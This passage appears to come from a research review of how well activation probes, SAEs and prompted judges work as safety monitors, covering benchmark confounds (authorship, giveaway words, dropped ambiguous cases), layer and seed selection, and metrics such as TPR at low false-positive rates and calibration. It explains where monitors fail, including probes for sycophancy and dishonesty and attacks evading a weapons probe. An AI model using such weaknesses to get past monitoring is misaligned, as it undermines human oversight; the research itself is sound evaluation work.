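AxBench's texts fall into three of four possible groups:

| Author | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Positives | Hard negatives, in the test set only |
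| Gemma | None | Ordinary negatives |

Gemma wrote AxBench's ordinary negatives because they are meant to represent its unsteered behaviour. That suits the benchmark's steering test, but it means the label correlates with which model wrote the text. In the training set, which has no hard negatives, GPT-4o-mini wrote every positive and Gemma wrote every negative. Difference in means subtracts the average activation on Gemma's texts from the average activation on GPT-4o-mini's, so the resulting vector includes any difference in style between the two models.

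Formatting may be one such difference. The prompt for the positives specifies plain text, while Gemma got no extra instructions. Several answers printed in the paper's appendices have bold headings and bulleted lists. AxBench's bag-of-words baseline splits texts at spaces, so it would count the asterisk before a bullet point as a word.

The hard negatives counter this cue because GPT-4o-mini wrote them too, but there are only about four per concept. A detector that recognised GPT-4o-mini's writing perfectly but ignored the concept couldn't tell those four from the positives, yet its AUROC would still be about 0.95, slightly above the 0.942 average for difference in means. This is an inference from AxBench's design, and it doesn't show that any detector relied on authorship. The concept is also easy to find in most of the texts, since the prompted judge averaged 0.929 without training examples.

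Experiments on other cues suggest that trained detectors would pick this one up. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, points out that a detector can respond to such a cue and still have a perfect AUROC. Let *T* be 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't, and define *N* the same way for the cue. A detector with the score *T* + 0.5*N* gives 1 or 1.5 to texts with the concept and 0 or 0.5 to the rest, so its AUROC is 1 even though the cue changes its score.

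Klein therefore measures how far the score moves when only the cue changes:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{average change in score when only the cue changes}}{\text{average score gap between texts with and without the concept}}$$

Klein trained detectors to tell surgeons' biographies from nurses', using data in which 90% of the surgeons were men and 90% of the nurses were women. A language model then swapped the pronouns, gendered nouns and first names in the test biographies. For Qwen2.5 7B, the swap moved scores by 9% to 42% of the gap between surgeons' and nurses' scores, depending on the detector, although these detectors had almost the same AUROC.

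Detectors can learn a cue that has no natural connection with the concept. In ordinary product reviews, people refer to themselves about equally often whether they are pleased or not. When Klein picked training reviews so that first-person wording went with negative sentiment 90% of the time, the detectors learned to use that wording. Balancing the training data mostly removed the effect. In AxBench's training data, a text's author predicts its label 100% of the time.

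If authorship matters in AxBench, it favours the methods that learn from labelled texts, including SAE-A. The plain SAE and the prompted judge have no labelled texts to learn from, so authorship could explain some of SAE-A's lead over the plain SAE.

A prompted judge can still react to style. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked language models to judge how likely it was that a conversation with a coding assistant was a test. To separate the assistant's style from the user's task, it showed each judge the user's first message with either the original reply or a reply the judge wrote itself. Compared with the user's message alone, replies in Claude's style raised the estimated probability by 0.09, and replies in GPT's style raised it by 0.31. Using the judges' own replies reduced the spread between sources from 0.147 to 0.096. The remaining spread suggests that differences between the tasks also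 mattered.

### Giveaway words

AxBench's bag-of-words score of 0.914 shows how well a classifier can do with vocabulary alone, but not which vocabulary it uses. The classifier could be relying on words related to the concept, words that GPT-4o-mini tends to use, or formatting marks.

The prompts probably make the concept more obvious than it would be in ordinary writing. They instruct GPT-4o-mini to avoid copying words from the concept's description, which should help, but they also instruct it to include the concept "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent". Square roots are easier to detect in a passage about air pollution that suddenly turns to them than in a passage where they come up naturally.

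*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar comparison for probes trained to detect sycophantic replies, and the results differ by model. When Gemma 3 12B wrote the replies, a classifier using weighted word counts had an AUROC of 0.97 on factual questions and 0.91 on questions of opinion, 0.01 to 0.03 below the probe. For Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 0.88 and 0.84, 0.03 to 0.08 below the probe. Gemma's sycophantic replies may use more distinctive language, which would make it hard to tell whether a probe detects anything else.

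McKenzie and colleagues tried to prevent this problem when they generated their high-stakes messages. They had GPT-4o write the situations first because it otherwise relied too heavily on particular words. To find the remaining giveaway words, they trained a bag-of-words classifier on the messages and checked which words were most predictive. They then removed the messages with the most misleading ones. Words such as "safety", "crisis" and "emergency" predicted high stakes, while words like "minor", "simple", "delightful" and "whiskers" predicted low stakes.

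The filter helped only partly, because word counts were still enough to classify most of the training data. McKenzie and colleagues also found that the probe sometimes misjudged high-stakes cases because of phrases such as "minor wound".

They checked for other shortcuts by training the probe on one language, tone, length or style and testing it on another, and none of these changes had a significant effect. Although the probe passed these checks within the generated data, it did worse on the outside datasets, where its AUROC averaged 0.916, compared with above 0.99 on generated test messages.

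### Leaving out the difficult cases

Generated benchmarks often consist of clear examples, either because the generator writes them that way or because researchers remove the unclear ones. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the stakes of each text from 1 to 10. They removed texts rated 4 to 7 or rated with low confidence from both the training and test data. One of the removed texts was about journalists checking claims that organic farming had helped the local economy.

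Leaving out texts with middling ratings makes detection look easier than it would be in real use, where a monitor has to score those texts too. Suppose that texts are spread evenly over the ten ratings, and a detector's score equals the rating plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3. The detector's AUROC is 0.94 on a test that compares only ratings of 1 to 3 with ratings of 8 to 10, but 0.86 on a test that compares 1 to 5 with 6 to 10.

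People often disagreed even about the texts that remained. McKenzie and colleagues rated 20 texts from each outside dataset themselves, with two people rating each text. They agreed with GPT-4o about whether the stakes were high 87% of the time, but with each other only 78% of the time. On a multilingual set of attempts to provoke harmful answers, they agreed with GPT-4o 75% of the time and with each other 58% of the time.

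The probe and the prompted Llama 3.3 70B outperformed the other detectors on that multilingual set. Both use the same model, and McKenzie and colleagues suggest that different language models may interpret "high stakes" differently on this set. If so, a detector's score depends partly on how closely its model's interpretation matches that of GPT-4o, which supplied the labels.

### Probes against text-only classifiers on XSTest and OR-Bench

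A test set can show whether a probe does more than spot keywords if both classes contain the same alarming words. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", and 200 unsafe ones, such as "How can I kill a person?" *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes on XSTest for four base models and compared them with classifiers that used only the text.

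Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups, each pairing a type of safe prompt with its unsafe counterpart, and always tested on a group left out of training, so a classifier couldn't succeed by memorising how a particular type of prompt was worded. The best text-only classifier used sequences of three to five characters.

Tsatsos then took detectors trained on all of XSTest and tested them on prompts from OR-Bench, which other authors wrote by a different method. The test used 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 that sound harmful but are benign. The last column of the table gives the share of benign prompts that each probe flagged at its default threshold.

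| Detector | AUROC on XSTest | AUROC on OR-Bench | Benign OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Probe, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |
| Best text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | – |

On XSTest, every probe beat the text-only classifier by at least 0.15. On OR-Bench, their lead ranged from 0.20 for the largest model to 0.03 for Llama, where the error margins overlap. The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, such as a request for health tips. They seem to respond partly to whether a request sounds harmful.

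Tsatsos trained the probes on only 450 prompts, and more varied training data might reduce the problem. OR-Bench's labels come from its own moderation process, so some apparent false alarms could be labelling errors.

*False Sense of Security* (2025) is more negative about probes. According to Tsatsos's summary, its probes for malicious prompts relied on trigger words and the phrasing of instructions. Simple word-count classifiers performed as well, and both failed on new kinds of data. One of its controls had a language model reword instructions without changing their meaning, which helps separate a prompt's content from its phrasing. McKenzie and colleagues' probe, by contrast, far outperformed word counts on outside data. How much a probe detects beyond wording evidently depends on both its training data and the test.

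### An audit of compliance detectors

Sadhu and colleagues examined which cues detectors use to classify whether a case breaks a regulation. Each case in their main dataset contains a rule, a scenario and an outcome, such as a fine for privacy violations. The outcome reveals the label, but removing outcomes lowered the average AUROC of difference in means only from 0.968 to 0.952.

Sadhu and colleagues explain that when someone chooses the label before writing the text, the label influences the choice of words throughout. This applies to any benchmark built by asking a model to write a positive or negative example. A direction trained to detect negative sentiment in film reviews scored 0.914 on the compliance cases, presumably because descriptions of violations tend to sound negative.

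Before running the experiments, the researchers decided that their detector had to beat the strongest simple baseline by a statistically significant margin in at least 12 of 20 areas of regulation, but it did so in only 11. They also judged four of seven public compliance benchmarks unsuitable for testing probes because word counts did too well on them. On DynaBench, one of the four, word counts scored 0.982 and difference in means scored 0.784.

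Detection was as good with no rule (AUROC 0.955) or a rule from a different area (also 0.955) as with the correct rule (0.952). With the rule but no scenario, the AUROC fell to 0.563. The detector's output therefore depended on whether the scenario sounded like a violation, not on whether it broke the given rule.

This could still be the dataset's fault, because the scenarios alone might reveal the right answers. Sadhu and colleagues therefore built a test in which neither the rule nor the scenario predicts the label by itself. Each of its 200 templates combines two rules with two scenarios, as in this invented example:

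| Rule | Data kept for 400 days | Data deleted after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Delete within 90 days | Violation | Compliant |
| Keep for at least 90 days | Compliant | Violation |

A detector that adds a score for the rule to a score for the scenario, as bag-of-words does, can't solve this. It would have to score the 400-day scenario above the 30-day one to get the top row right, and below it to get the bottom row right. A linear probe could succeed only if the model had already combined the rule and the scenario in its activations.

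Word counts had an AUROC of exactly 0.500. Difference in means, calibrated on the earlier data, scored between 0.50 and 0.54. The best probe that Sadhu and colleagues retrained on the new test, a small neural network on Qwen3 8B's activations, reached 0.670.

Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard also scored near chance, but they couldn't have solved the task because they never receive the rule. Latent Policy Guard receives the rule but scored only 0.535. In another test, it correctly identified the relevant clause more than 90% of the time, yet replacing that clause with one that permitted the behaviour changed only 7.1% of its verdicts.

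A prompted judge scored 0.507 when it had to answer with a single token, and 0.849 on a sample of 40 templates when it could reason first. The sample is small, and reasoning takes far more computation, but the result shows that the task is solvable. It also shows a difference between methods that the ordinary compliance benchmarks would not have revealed.

### Checks for a generated benchmark

Benchmark designers can keep a text's author from predicting its label by having each model write texts both with and without the concept. AxBench's published prompts already include one for generating answers that don't mention a given concept, so GPT-4o-mini could also write ordinary negatives. The benchmark should also report the AUROC on hard negatives separately. *Retrieval is Enough* does this for ten AxBench concepts, and finds that its agent scores 0.10 higher on them than a language model fine-tuned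 to answer questions about activations. Four hard negatives per concept are too few to judge a single concept, but AxBench has about 2,000 for each layer, enough for a useful average.

Every comparison should include a text-only classifier trained on the same examples as the probes. It should use characters and formatting as well as words, since character sequences did better than words on XSTest. Tsatsos recommends making this comparison on at least one dataset that the probe wasn't trained on. If the text-only classifier is nearly perfect, the benchmark needs harder texts before it can show whether activations add anything.

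Researchers can also test for particular cues directly. Agarwal masked the words most closely associated with a related concept, such as contrast when the target was hedging, and tested the probes again. Most results barely changed, and no concept showed a consistently large drop. This suggests that the probes didn't rely heavily on the related concepts Agarwal chose, but the method can't reveal a cue that nobody thought to test.

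Klein found that if a cue matters, it can help to choose the detector that does best on development texts where the cue and the label disagree, instead of the one with the highest overall AUROC. For Qwen2.5 7B, this reduced the sensitivity to gender in the biographies from 0.22 to 0.13 and lowered AUROC by only 0.001.

A generated benchmark should include some texts that no model was prompted to write for it, labeled by people who did not help build the detectors. Ambiguous texts should stay in the test set as a separate group, with a record of how often the annotators agreed on them.

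## How far do rankings depend on layer, tuning and choice of concepts?

Layer, tuning and choice of concepts heavily affect the order of the leading methods, but mostly don't affect the large gaps between strong and weak methods. The same seven methods lead in all four of AxBench's settings, but ReFT-r1 ranks first in three settings and sixth in the other. On a test of regulatory compliance, changing only the rule for combining tokens drops difference in means from above a prompted judge to below it.

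### Rank changes in AxBench

The table ranks the seven leading methods by AUROC in each of AxBench's four settings.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| DiffMean | 2 | 3 (tie) | 2 | 3 |
| Linear probe | 3 | 3 (tie) | 4 | 2 |
| Supervised steering vector | 4 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| SAE-A | 5 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Prompting | 6 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
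| Bag of words | 7 | 5 | 7 | 4 |

The seven methods in this group score at least 0.854 in every setting, and the other five never score above 0.809.

Between the first and last columns, ReFT-r1 fell from 0.952 to 0.869 and prompting rose from 0.910 to 0.943. Prompting ranked third at layer 20 of the 9B model with 0.940, so it moved into first place at layer 31 mainly because ReFT-r1 and DiffMean got worse. It leads the linear probe there by only 0.001.

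The texts also differ between columns, which could help explain why prompting's score changes even though it doesn't depend on any layer. Wu and colleagues drew separate concept lists, in which the share of concepts about code ranges from 21% to 28%, and each Gemma model wrote the ordinary negatives for its own columns. Moving from a 2B column to a 9B column therefore changes the model being tested, the layer, the concepts and the model that wrote nearly half the test texts.

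It would be hard to correct for this by adjusting for text difficulty, because the bag-of-words baseline did best in the second column and the judge did best in the fourth, though neither uses a layer.

Comparing two layers of the same model removes some of these differences. From layer 20 to layer 31 of the 9B model, ReFT-r1's score fell by 0.097, the supervised steering vector's by 0.056 and DiffMean's by 0.034, while the probe's rose by 0.009. The two methods that fell most are both trained on their effect on the model's output, which may make them worse detectors late in the model. But both improved from layer 10 to layer 20 of the 2B model, which has 26 layers, so its layer 20 is proportionally about as deep as layer 31 of the 9B model's 42.

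Tuning is another possible cause. Wu and colleagues chose one set of training settings for each model and used it at both layers, so ReFT-r1's settings may have suited layer 20 better than layer 31. To isolate the effect of the layer, they would have to test the same concepts at every layer and tune each method for each layer.

One of their side experiments does hold the concepts fixed while changing the model. They trained ReFT-r1 on the 2B model using the 9B model's concepts, then used concepts outside the test list to learn a linear map between the two models' directions. At layer 20 of the 9B model, the translated directions scored 0.974, compared with 0.966 for directions trained there. Translating from the 9B model to the 2B model gave 0.954 instead of 0.965. At this layer, it made little difference which of the two models ReFT-r1 learned from.

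### The best layer differs between studies and methods

McKenzie and colleagues' probe for high-stakes conversations read layer 31 of 80, but the final layers worked best in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros, 2026). Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros trained a logistic regression on the last token's activation at every layer of four models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using 400 social media posts from one dataset and 600 from another. In all eight combinations of model and dataset, the best layer was the last or next to last, which they describe as 93 to 97% of the model's depth.

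The best layer was chosen using the same cross-validation scores that are reported, so those scores are slightly too high. Late layers probably do work better, since AUROC rose through the network. But the studies differ in concept, model size and the rule for combining tokens, and any of these could explain why their best layers are at different depths.

The best layer can also depend on the method. In Llama 3.2 3B, on the larger dataset, the probe improved until layer 27 of 28, but the difference-in-means direction separated the classes best at layer 14. Its average scores for the two classes were 2.20 standard deviations apart at layer 14 and 2.08 at layer 27. If the scores are normally distributed, these gaps correspond to AUROCs of about 0.94 and 0.93, so using layer 27 for both methods would have lowered the difference-in-means AUROC by only about 0.01.

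The choice of model mattered more for this comparison. At Gemma 3 4B's best layer, DiffMean's gap was only 1.18 standard deviations, or an AUROC of about 0.80, while the probe scored 0.97. The probe therefore beat DiffMean by about 0.17 on Gemma, compared with 0.04 on Llama for the same posts. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros suggest that Gemma spreads the concept over many directions, which a probe can combine. They seem to have measured the gaps on the same posts they used to define the direction, so DiffMean would probably do somewhat worse on new posts.

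A direction computed at one layer may be useless at another. In this study, directions from the first and last thirds of a network had an average cosine similarity of only 0.14 to 0.38, depending on the model and dataset. Directions from neighbouring layers were more similar, averaging 0.76 to 0.92.

The exact layer may not matter much, as long as the direction is computed at the layer where it will be used. Sadhu and colleagues chose a layer separately for each of 20 areas of regulation, but using one layer for all 20 would have lowered AUROC by less than 0.01.

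Another solution is to read every layer. This let fewer attacks past Cunningham and colleagues' weapons probe, but it usually requires more labelled examples.

### How a search raises the best score

In Sadhu and colleagues' compliance study, choosing the best of 17 layers on validation texts raised the average AUROC of random directions to 0.71 on separate test texts. They call this baseline a selection null.

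The high scores persist on new texts because a random direction usually overlaps a little with the real difference between the classes. Its AUROC might be 0.6 at one layer and 0.4 at another, and the search keeps the layer where the overlap happens to point the right way. Separate test texts protect against scores that were high by chance on particular texts, but this overlap is also present in the test texts.

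If the AUROCs at the 17 layers were independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation σ, the best would average about

$$0.5 + 1.79\,\sigma$$

so σ = 0.12 would be enough to give 0.71. Real layers aren't independent, which makes the search less effective for a given σ.

A larger search raises the null further. Sadhu and colleagues also tested a direction, found without any compliance labels, that tracks whether a model refuses requests. It scored 0.863, but random directions given the same larger search scored 0.775. The null also depends on the task, so each study has to measure its own. It was between 0.50 and 0.65 for true and false statements and for the sentiment of film reviews. For sentiment, it was still 0.586 with 2,000 pairs of texts.

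Choosing a layer helps a good direction much less than a random one, since using one layer for all 20 areas lowers the score only slightly. The null therefore doesn't imply that the search added 0.21 to the 0.952 for difference in means. The null matters most for weak results. On this task, a direction that scores 0.75 after a search over layers is barely better than a random direction given the same search.

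AxBench chose its layers to match the published SAEs, so its scores don't have this problem. But it tuned some methods more than others. The listed settings allow 192 combinations for the linear probe on the 2B model and 24 for bag-of-words. DiffMean has nothing to tune, which makes its tie with the probe more impressive. Wu and colleagues tuned the methods on ten concepts that are also in the test lists, but this could hardly change the averages, because an extra 0.05 on ten concepts adds only 0.001 to a mean over 500.

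The rule for combining tokens can matter more than the method. In Sadhu and colleagues' tests, difference in means scored 0.952 with the last token, 0.885 with the maximum of each activation entry across tokens, and 0.853 with the average over all tokens. A prompted 8B judge and a classifier based on weighted word counts both scored about 0.90 on the same task, so difference in means beat them only when it used the last token. Replacing the averages in difference in means with medians changed the score by 0.001.

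Even the last-token rule worked less well when the researchers put the regulation after the case instead of before it. AUROC fell to 0.668 because the last token no longer belonged to the case.

Baselines need to be set up with the same care. The guard model WildGuard had an AUROC of 0.785 when Sadhu and colleagues presented each case as a user's request and 0.875 when they presented it as a model's response. In an earlier draft, they had used the weaker format for three guard models, which understated the models' AUROCs by 0.02 to 0.09.

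Kantamneni and colleagues' quiver test limits selection effects by using validation data to choose methods, but it can't correct for a badly configured method.

### Random seeds and probe designs

Neural-network probes start training from random weights, so one design can produce different detectors. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their Gemini probes with 100 random seeds and kept the seed with the lowest weighted error on validation data. Compared with a typical seed, this reduced test error by 0.8 percentage points on average across designs, and by 0.3 points for the median design.

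The choice of design made a larger difference than the choice of seed. With typical seeds, the test error was 6.4% for a linear probe that averages token scores and 2.5% for the best design. Kramár and colleagues describe this improvement as more than 13 times the gain from choosing a seed, based on the median gain. With the average gain, the ratio is about five. They also picked the best design by its test error, which slightly favours design in this comparison.

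To check whether differences between designs were due to luck, the researchers repeatedly resampled the seeds, picked the best one for each design on validation data and compared test errors. Their selected probe, which applies attention within short windows, beat the linear probes every time and the ordinary attention probe more than 99% of the time. But it beat a design found by AlphaEvolve, Google's automated search system, only 51% of the time. This is good evidence that the new designs beat the old ones, but it doesn't identify a single best design. All the probes read the same middle layer, so we can't tell from this study how much the choice of layer matters compared with the choice of design.

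### How large does a difference have to be?

Scores can also change when someone repeats an evaluation. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured this for SAEBench, a standard set of tests for comparing SAEs. The audit doesn't cover ordinary probes or prompting, but two of the tests involve detection. They train a probe on a few SAE units, one using five datasets and the other using Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks.

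Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE for Gemma 2 2B, changing only the random seed. If *s* is the standard deviation of the five scores, the smallest reliable difference between two single runs is

$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

The factor √2 accounts for the noise in both scores, and 2.78 is the cut-off for 95% confidence when the estimate of *s* comes from five runs.

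| Test | Units per probe | Mean accuracy | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five datasets | 1 | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Five datasets | 5 | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| 113 tasks | 1 | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| 113 tasks | 5 | 0.800 | 0.008 |

If a new SAE scores 0.74 and an old one scores 0.72 on five datasets with one unit, the new one is not reliably better. The same gap across 113 tasks would be convincing, at least for those two SAEs.

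Randomness in training can also change the rankings. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, three times each with different seeds. The versions differed only in the number of nested levels. On nine metrics, including the five-dataset test with one unit and the 113-task test with 16 units, a different version won with each seed. If winners were picked at random, this would happen three times in eight.

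Only seven of 34 metrics could distinguish the four versions with confidence. Four of the seven measure how well an SAE reconstructs activations, and two are scores on the 113-task test, using one unit and five units. Rankings of the versions by different metrics barely agreed, with an average rank correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for SAEs that Chanin had deliberately made very different.

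A small gain from a new SAE design in a single training run is therefore weak evidence that the design is better. In AxBench, the gap of 0.247 between DiffMean and the plain SAE is far too large to be this kind of noise. But the averages of the top three methods are within 0.004 of one another, so their order could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

### Concepts drawn from SAE labels

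AxBench takes its concepts from descriptions of SAE units, so it never tests concepts that the SAE failed to learn. Its concepts also share the descriptions' focus on particular kinds of words. The paper's ten sample concepts include references to academic papers, layout attributes in a user interface and elements of C++ syntax. None of the ten requires the sort of judgment a safety monitor has to make, such as whether a request is harmful. Concepts tied to particular words suit bag-of-words classifiers and any detector that can succeed by finding a single revealing token.

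Sadhu and colleagues' results suggest how much the choice of concepts could matter. They compared difference in means with the strongest word-based classifier on 14 compliance and safety benchmarks, and each did better on seven. Difference in means was ahead by 0.092 on WildGuard's test data and behind by 0.198 on DynaBench, although it was limited to the first 512 tokens of DynaBench's long transcripts. In AxBench, difference in means had an average lead of 0.028 over word counts.

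Results can differ between datasets even for the same concept. In the self-harm study, every model's best probe scored 0.14 to 0.22 higher on one dataset than on the other. Gemma 3 4B had the best probe on the harder dataset and Llama 3.2 3B on the easier one. The harder dataset had more figurative language, and probes on it often missed self-harm posts that used metaphors and flagged posts about mental health advocacy.

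### What MAxBench measures

*MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) uses six everyday categories (animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years) instead of SAE labels. But it measures steering, so its results can't be used to check AxBench's detection ranking.

Each of these categories has many members, and the benchmark tests whether a method has found the region of activation space that represents them all. For each method, Appapogu and colleagues sample points *s* from the region it found and mix them into the model's activations:

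$$h' = (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha s$$

They then examine what the model writes. A good region for animals should make the model write about animals and nothing unrelated, which they call exclusivity. Different points in the region should also make it write about many different animals, which they call completeness.

In a comparison of ten methods on four models, regions with several dimensions and an offset from the origin steered more reliably than single directions such as DiffMean and ReFT-r1, and covered more of each category. Much of the advantage came from the offset, which is the average activation of the positive examples. No method consistently beat prompting, which agrees with AxBench's steering results.

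Earlier research found that models tend to represent the days of the week as points on a circle. A detector that uses a single direction might be able to tell that a text mentions a day, but identifying which day would take at least two directions, because the detector would have to locate a point on the circle. AxBench tests only whether detectors can tell that a concept is present, so it doesn't measure whether they can identify the day.

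## Which metric shows whether a detector is usable?

The most useful metric for a monitor is usually the true positive rate (TPR) at a false positive rate (FPR) its users can tolerate. Evaluators should fix the threshold in advance and count false positives on realistic texts. Most of the rankings so far use AUROC, which averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would choose. McKenzie and colleagues' probe for high-stakes conversations had an average AUROC of about 0.92, but at an FPR of 1% their best probe detected only 43% of the high-stakes texts.

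### What AUROC averages over

The area under the ROC curve is the average true positive rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%. False positive rates up to 1% make up only a hundredth of that range, but they are the only ones a company can use if it must not block more than one harmless message in 100.

Two detectors with the same AUROC of 0.80 can find very different shares of the positives at an FPR of 1%. If the first ranks 60% of the positives above every negative and the remaining 40% at random, its AUROC is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × ½ = 0.80, and it finds about 60% of the positives at that FPR. If the second detector's scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for each class, it finds only 13%.

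A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless at low false positive rates. Suppose 5% of the negatives score higher than every positive, and every positive scores higher than the remaining negatives. The AUROC is then 0.95, but any threshold with a false positive rate below 5% misses every positive.

For two bell curves of equal width, the relationship is

$$\text{TPR} = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}) + \Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR})\right)$$

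where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Φ used earlier for the share of a bell curve below a given point.

| AUROC | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 57% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 75% | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 83% | 58% |

An increase from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small, but at an FPR of 0.1% it more than doubles the share of positives found.

Real scores don't follow bell curves exactly, so the two metrics can rank improvements differently. When Tyagi and Heimersheim added more negatives to training sets with 1 to 10 positives, AUROC rose slightly more for dishonest answers than for spam. But TPR at 1% FPR rose by 0.093 for spam and only 0.034 for dishonest answers.

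### Low false positive rates and rare positives

The best language model in McKenzie and colleagues' study found 55% of high-stakes texts at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, so it also missed nearly half. The detectors' ranking also depended on the metric. In the paper's main comparison, the probe had a higher AUROC than a prompted Llama 3.1 8B but found a smaller share of high-stakes texts at 1% FPR. On harmful requests to a chatbot, the probes had a better ROC curve overall than the fine-tuned models, but at low FPRs both did about equally poorly and much worse than the prompted judge.

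A test set needs many negatives to measure a false positive rate (FPR) as low as 1%. The smallest of the six datasets has only 43 negatives (low-stakes texts), so a detector can stay within a 1% FPR there only by producing no false positives.

Half of the texts in these tests were high-stakes. In ordinary use the share is probably much lower, and this changes how many flags are correct. If a share π of texts is positive, then

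$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

Suppose one message in 1,000 is high-stakes. Among 100,000 messages, 100 are high-stakes, and the probe finds 43 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999 messages. Only 43 of its 1,042 flags, about 4%, are correct. In the balanced test, 98% of its flags would be correct at the same threshold.

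The best language model's precision would be only 5%, because precision depends mostly on the FPR when positives are rare. Lowering the probe's FPR to 0.1% would raise its precision to 30% if it still found 43% of the positives, but a stricter threshold would make it miss more of them.

Whether a precision of 4% is acceptable depends on what happens to a flagged message. If the system blocks it, about 23 harmless messages are blocked for every high-stakes one. If the system sends it to a language model for a second check, that model reads only about 1% of traffic. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that their probes couldn't work alone where false positives affect users directly. They suggest that an FPR of 20 to 40% could be reasonable for a first filter, since at that rate the probes find many more of the high-stakes messages. Such a filter would send far more traffic to the second check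 than the probe in Anthropic's production system, which passes on about 5.5%.

### F1 and the choice of threshold

F1 combines precision and recall at a single threshold. In terms of the numbers of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN), it is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

A false alarm and a missed positive therefore count equally, even if one does more harm in practice. The weighted error in the Gemini study instead gives each an explicit weight.

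F1 also depends on how common positives are. A detector that flags everything has an F1 of 0.67 if half the texts are positive and 0.02 if 1% are. An F1 of 0.67 on a balanced test is therefore no evidence that a detector works, and F1 scores from tests with different shares of positives aren't comparable.

In AxBench's test with rare concepts, Wu and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each method its highest F1 on the test texts. This makes the scores too high, because the threshold can fit chance features of the sample. For example, if there happens to be a gap with no negatives just below a positive text's score, the threshold can be set in that gap. On new texts, some negatives would probably score there.

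*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) shows that F1 is particularly prone to this problem. If a detector's scores are unrelated to the labels, the best it can do is to flag everything. But if a share *b* of the texts is positive, there is a probability *b* that the highest-scoring text is one of them. A threshold just below that text then has perfect precision on the sample. Its F1 beats flagging everything whenever the number of texts is less than

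$$\frac{1-b}{b^2}$$

For *b* = 1%, this is 9,900 texts. AxBench's test has about 3,700 texts per concept, 36 of them positive, which is well below that number, so this can happen there. But a useless detector's F1 would rise only from 0.02 to 0.05, and only for about one concept in 100. The search probably inflates most methods' scores somewhat, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the scores. A prompted judge that gives only three ratings benefits least because it has few thresholds to choose from.

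AxBench's rescaling also uses the test set. For each concept, Wu and colleagues map a method's lowest test score to 0 and its highest to 1. If three texts score 2, 4 and 10, the middle one gets 0.25. Adding a text that scores 18 would lower that to 0.125, although the detector hasn't changed. Rescaling keeps the texts in the same order, but the raw score a new text needs to pass a threshold of 0.2 depends on which texts were in the test set, and the rescaled scores can't be read as probabilities.

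### Calibration

A detector is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the concept is present. Among texts that it gives a probability of 0.8, about 80% should be positive. Researchers usually check this by sorting texts into bins by stated probability and comparing each bin's average probability with its share of positives. The expected calibration error averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\bar p_b - \bar y_b\big|$$

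Here $n_b$ of the *n* texts are in bin *b*, $\bar p_b$ is the average probability the detector gives them, and $\bar y_b$ is the share of them that are positive. Suppose a detector gives 100 texts a probability of 0.9, and 70 are positive. It gives another 100 a probability of 0.2, and 10 are positive. The gaps are 0.2 and 0.1, so the error is 0.15.

Good ranking doesn't ensure good calibration. Squaring a calibrated detector's probabilities turns 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.5 into 0.25, which makes them too low but leaves the order of the texts and the AUROC unchanged. A well-calibrated detector can also be useless for ranking. If 1% of texts are positive, a detector that gives every text a probability of 0.01 is perfectly calibrated but can't separate positive texts from negative ones.

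McKenzie and colleagues plotted calibration curves for their three best kinds of probe on all six test datasets. The probes mostly gave probabilities that were too low compared with GPT-4o's labels. Calibration was worst on the mental health statements, where the probes also ranked texts poorly, and on the smallest dataset, where each bin held only a few texts. Most of the prompted and fine-tuned language models were also poorly calibrated. Because of this poor calibration, their cascade sent texts with scores near the median to the language model, instead of texts with probabilities near 0.5.

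A probe that gives slightly low probabilities on a balanced test could give far too high ones in real use if positives are much rarer there. Suppose a detector is well calibrated on a balanced test and gives a text a probability of 90%, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only one text in 1,000 is positive in use, and the scores within each class are distributed as before, the odds have to be multiplied by 1/999, which makes the correct probability about 0.9%.

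Someone with labelled texts from the real traffic can correct the probabilities by fitting an increasing function to the scores. This doesn't improve the ranking, so it can't fix a detector that gives many harmless texts the highest scores.

### Thresholds that don't carry over

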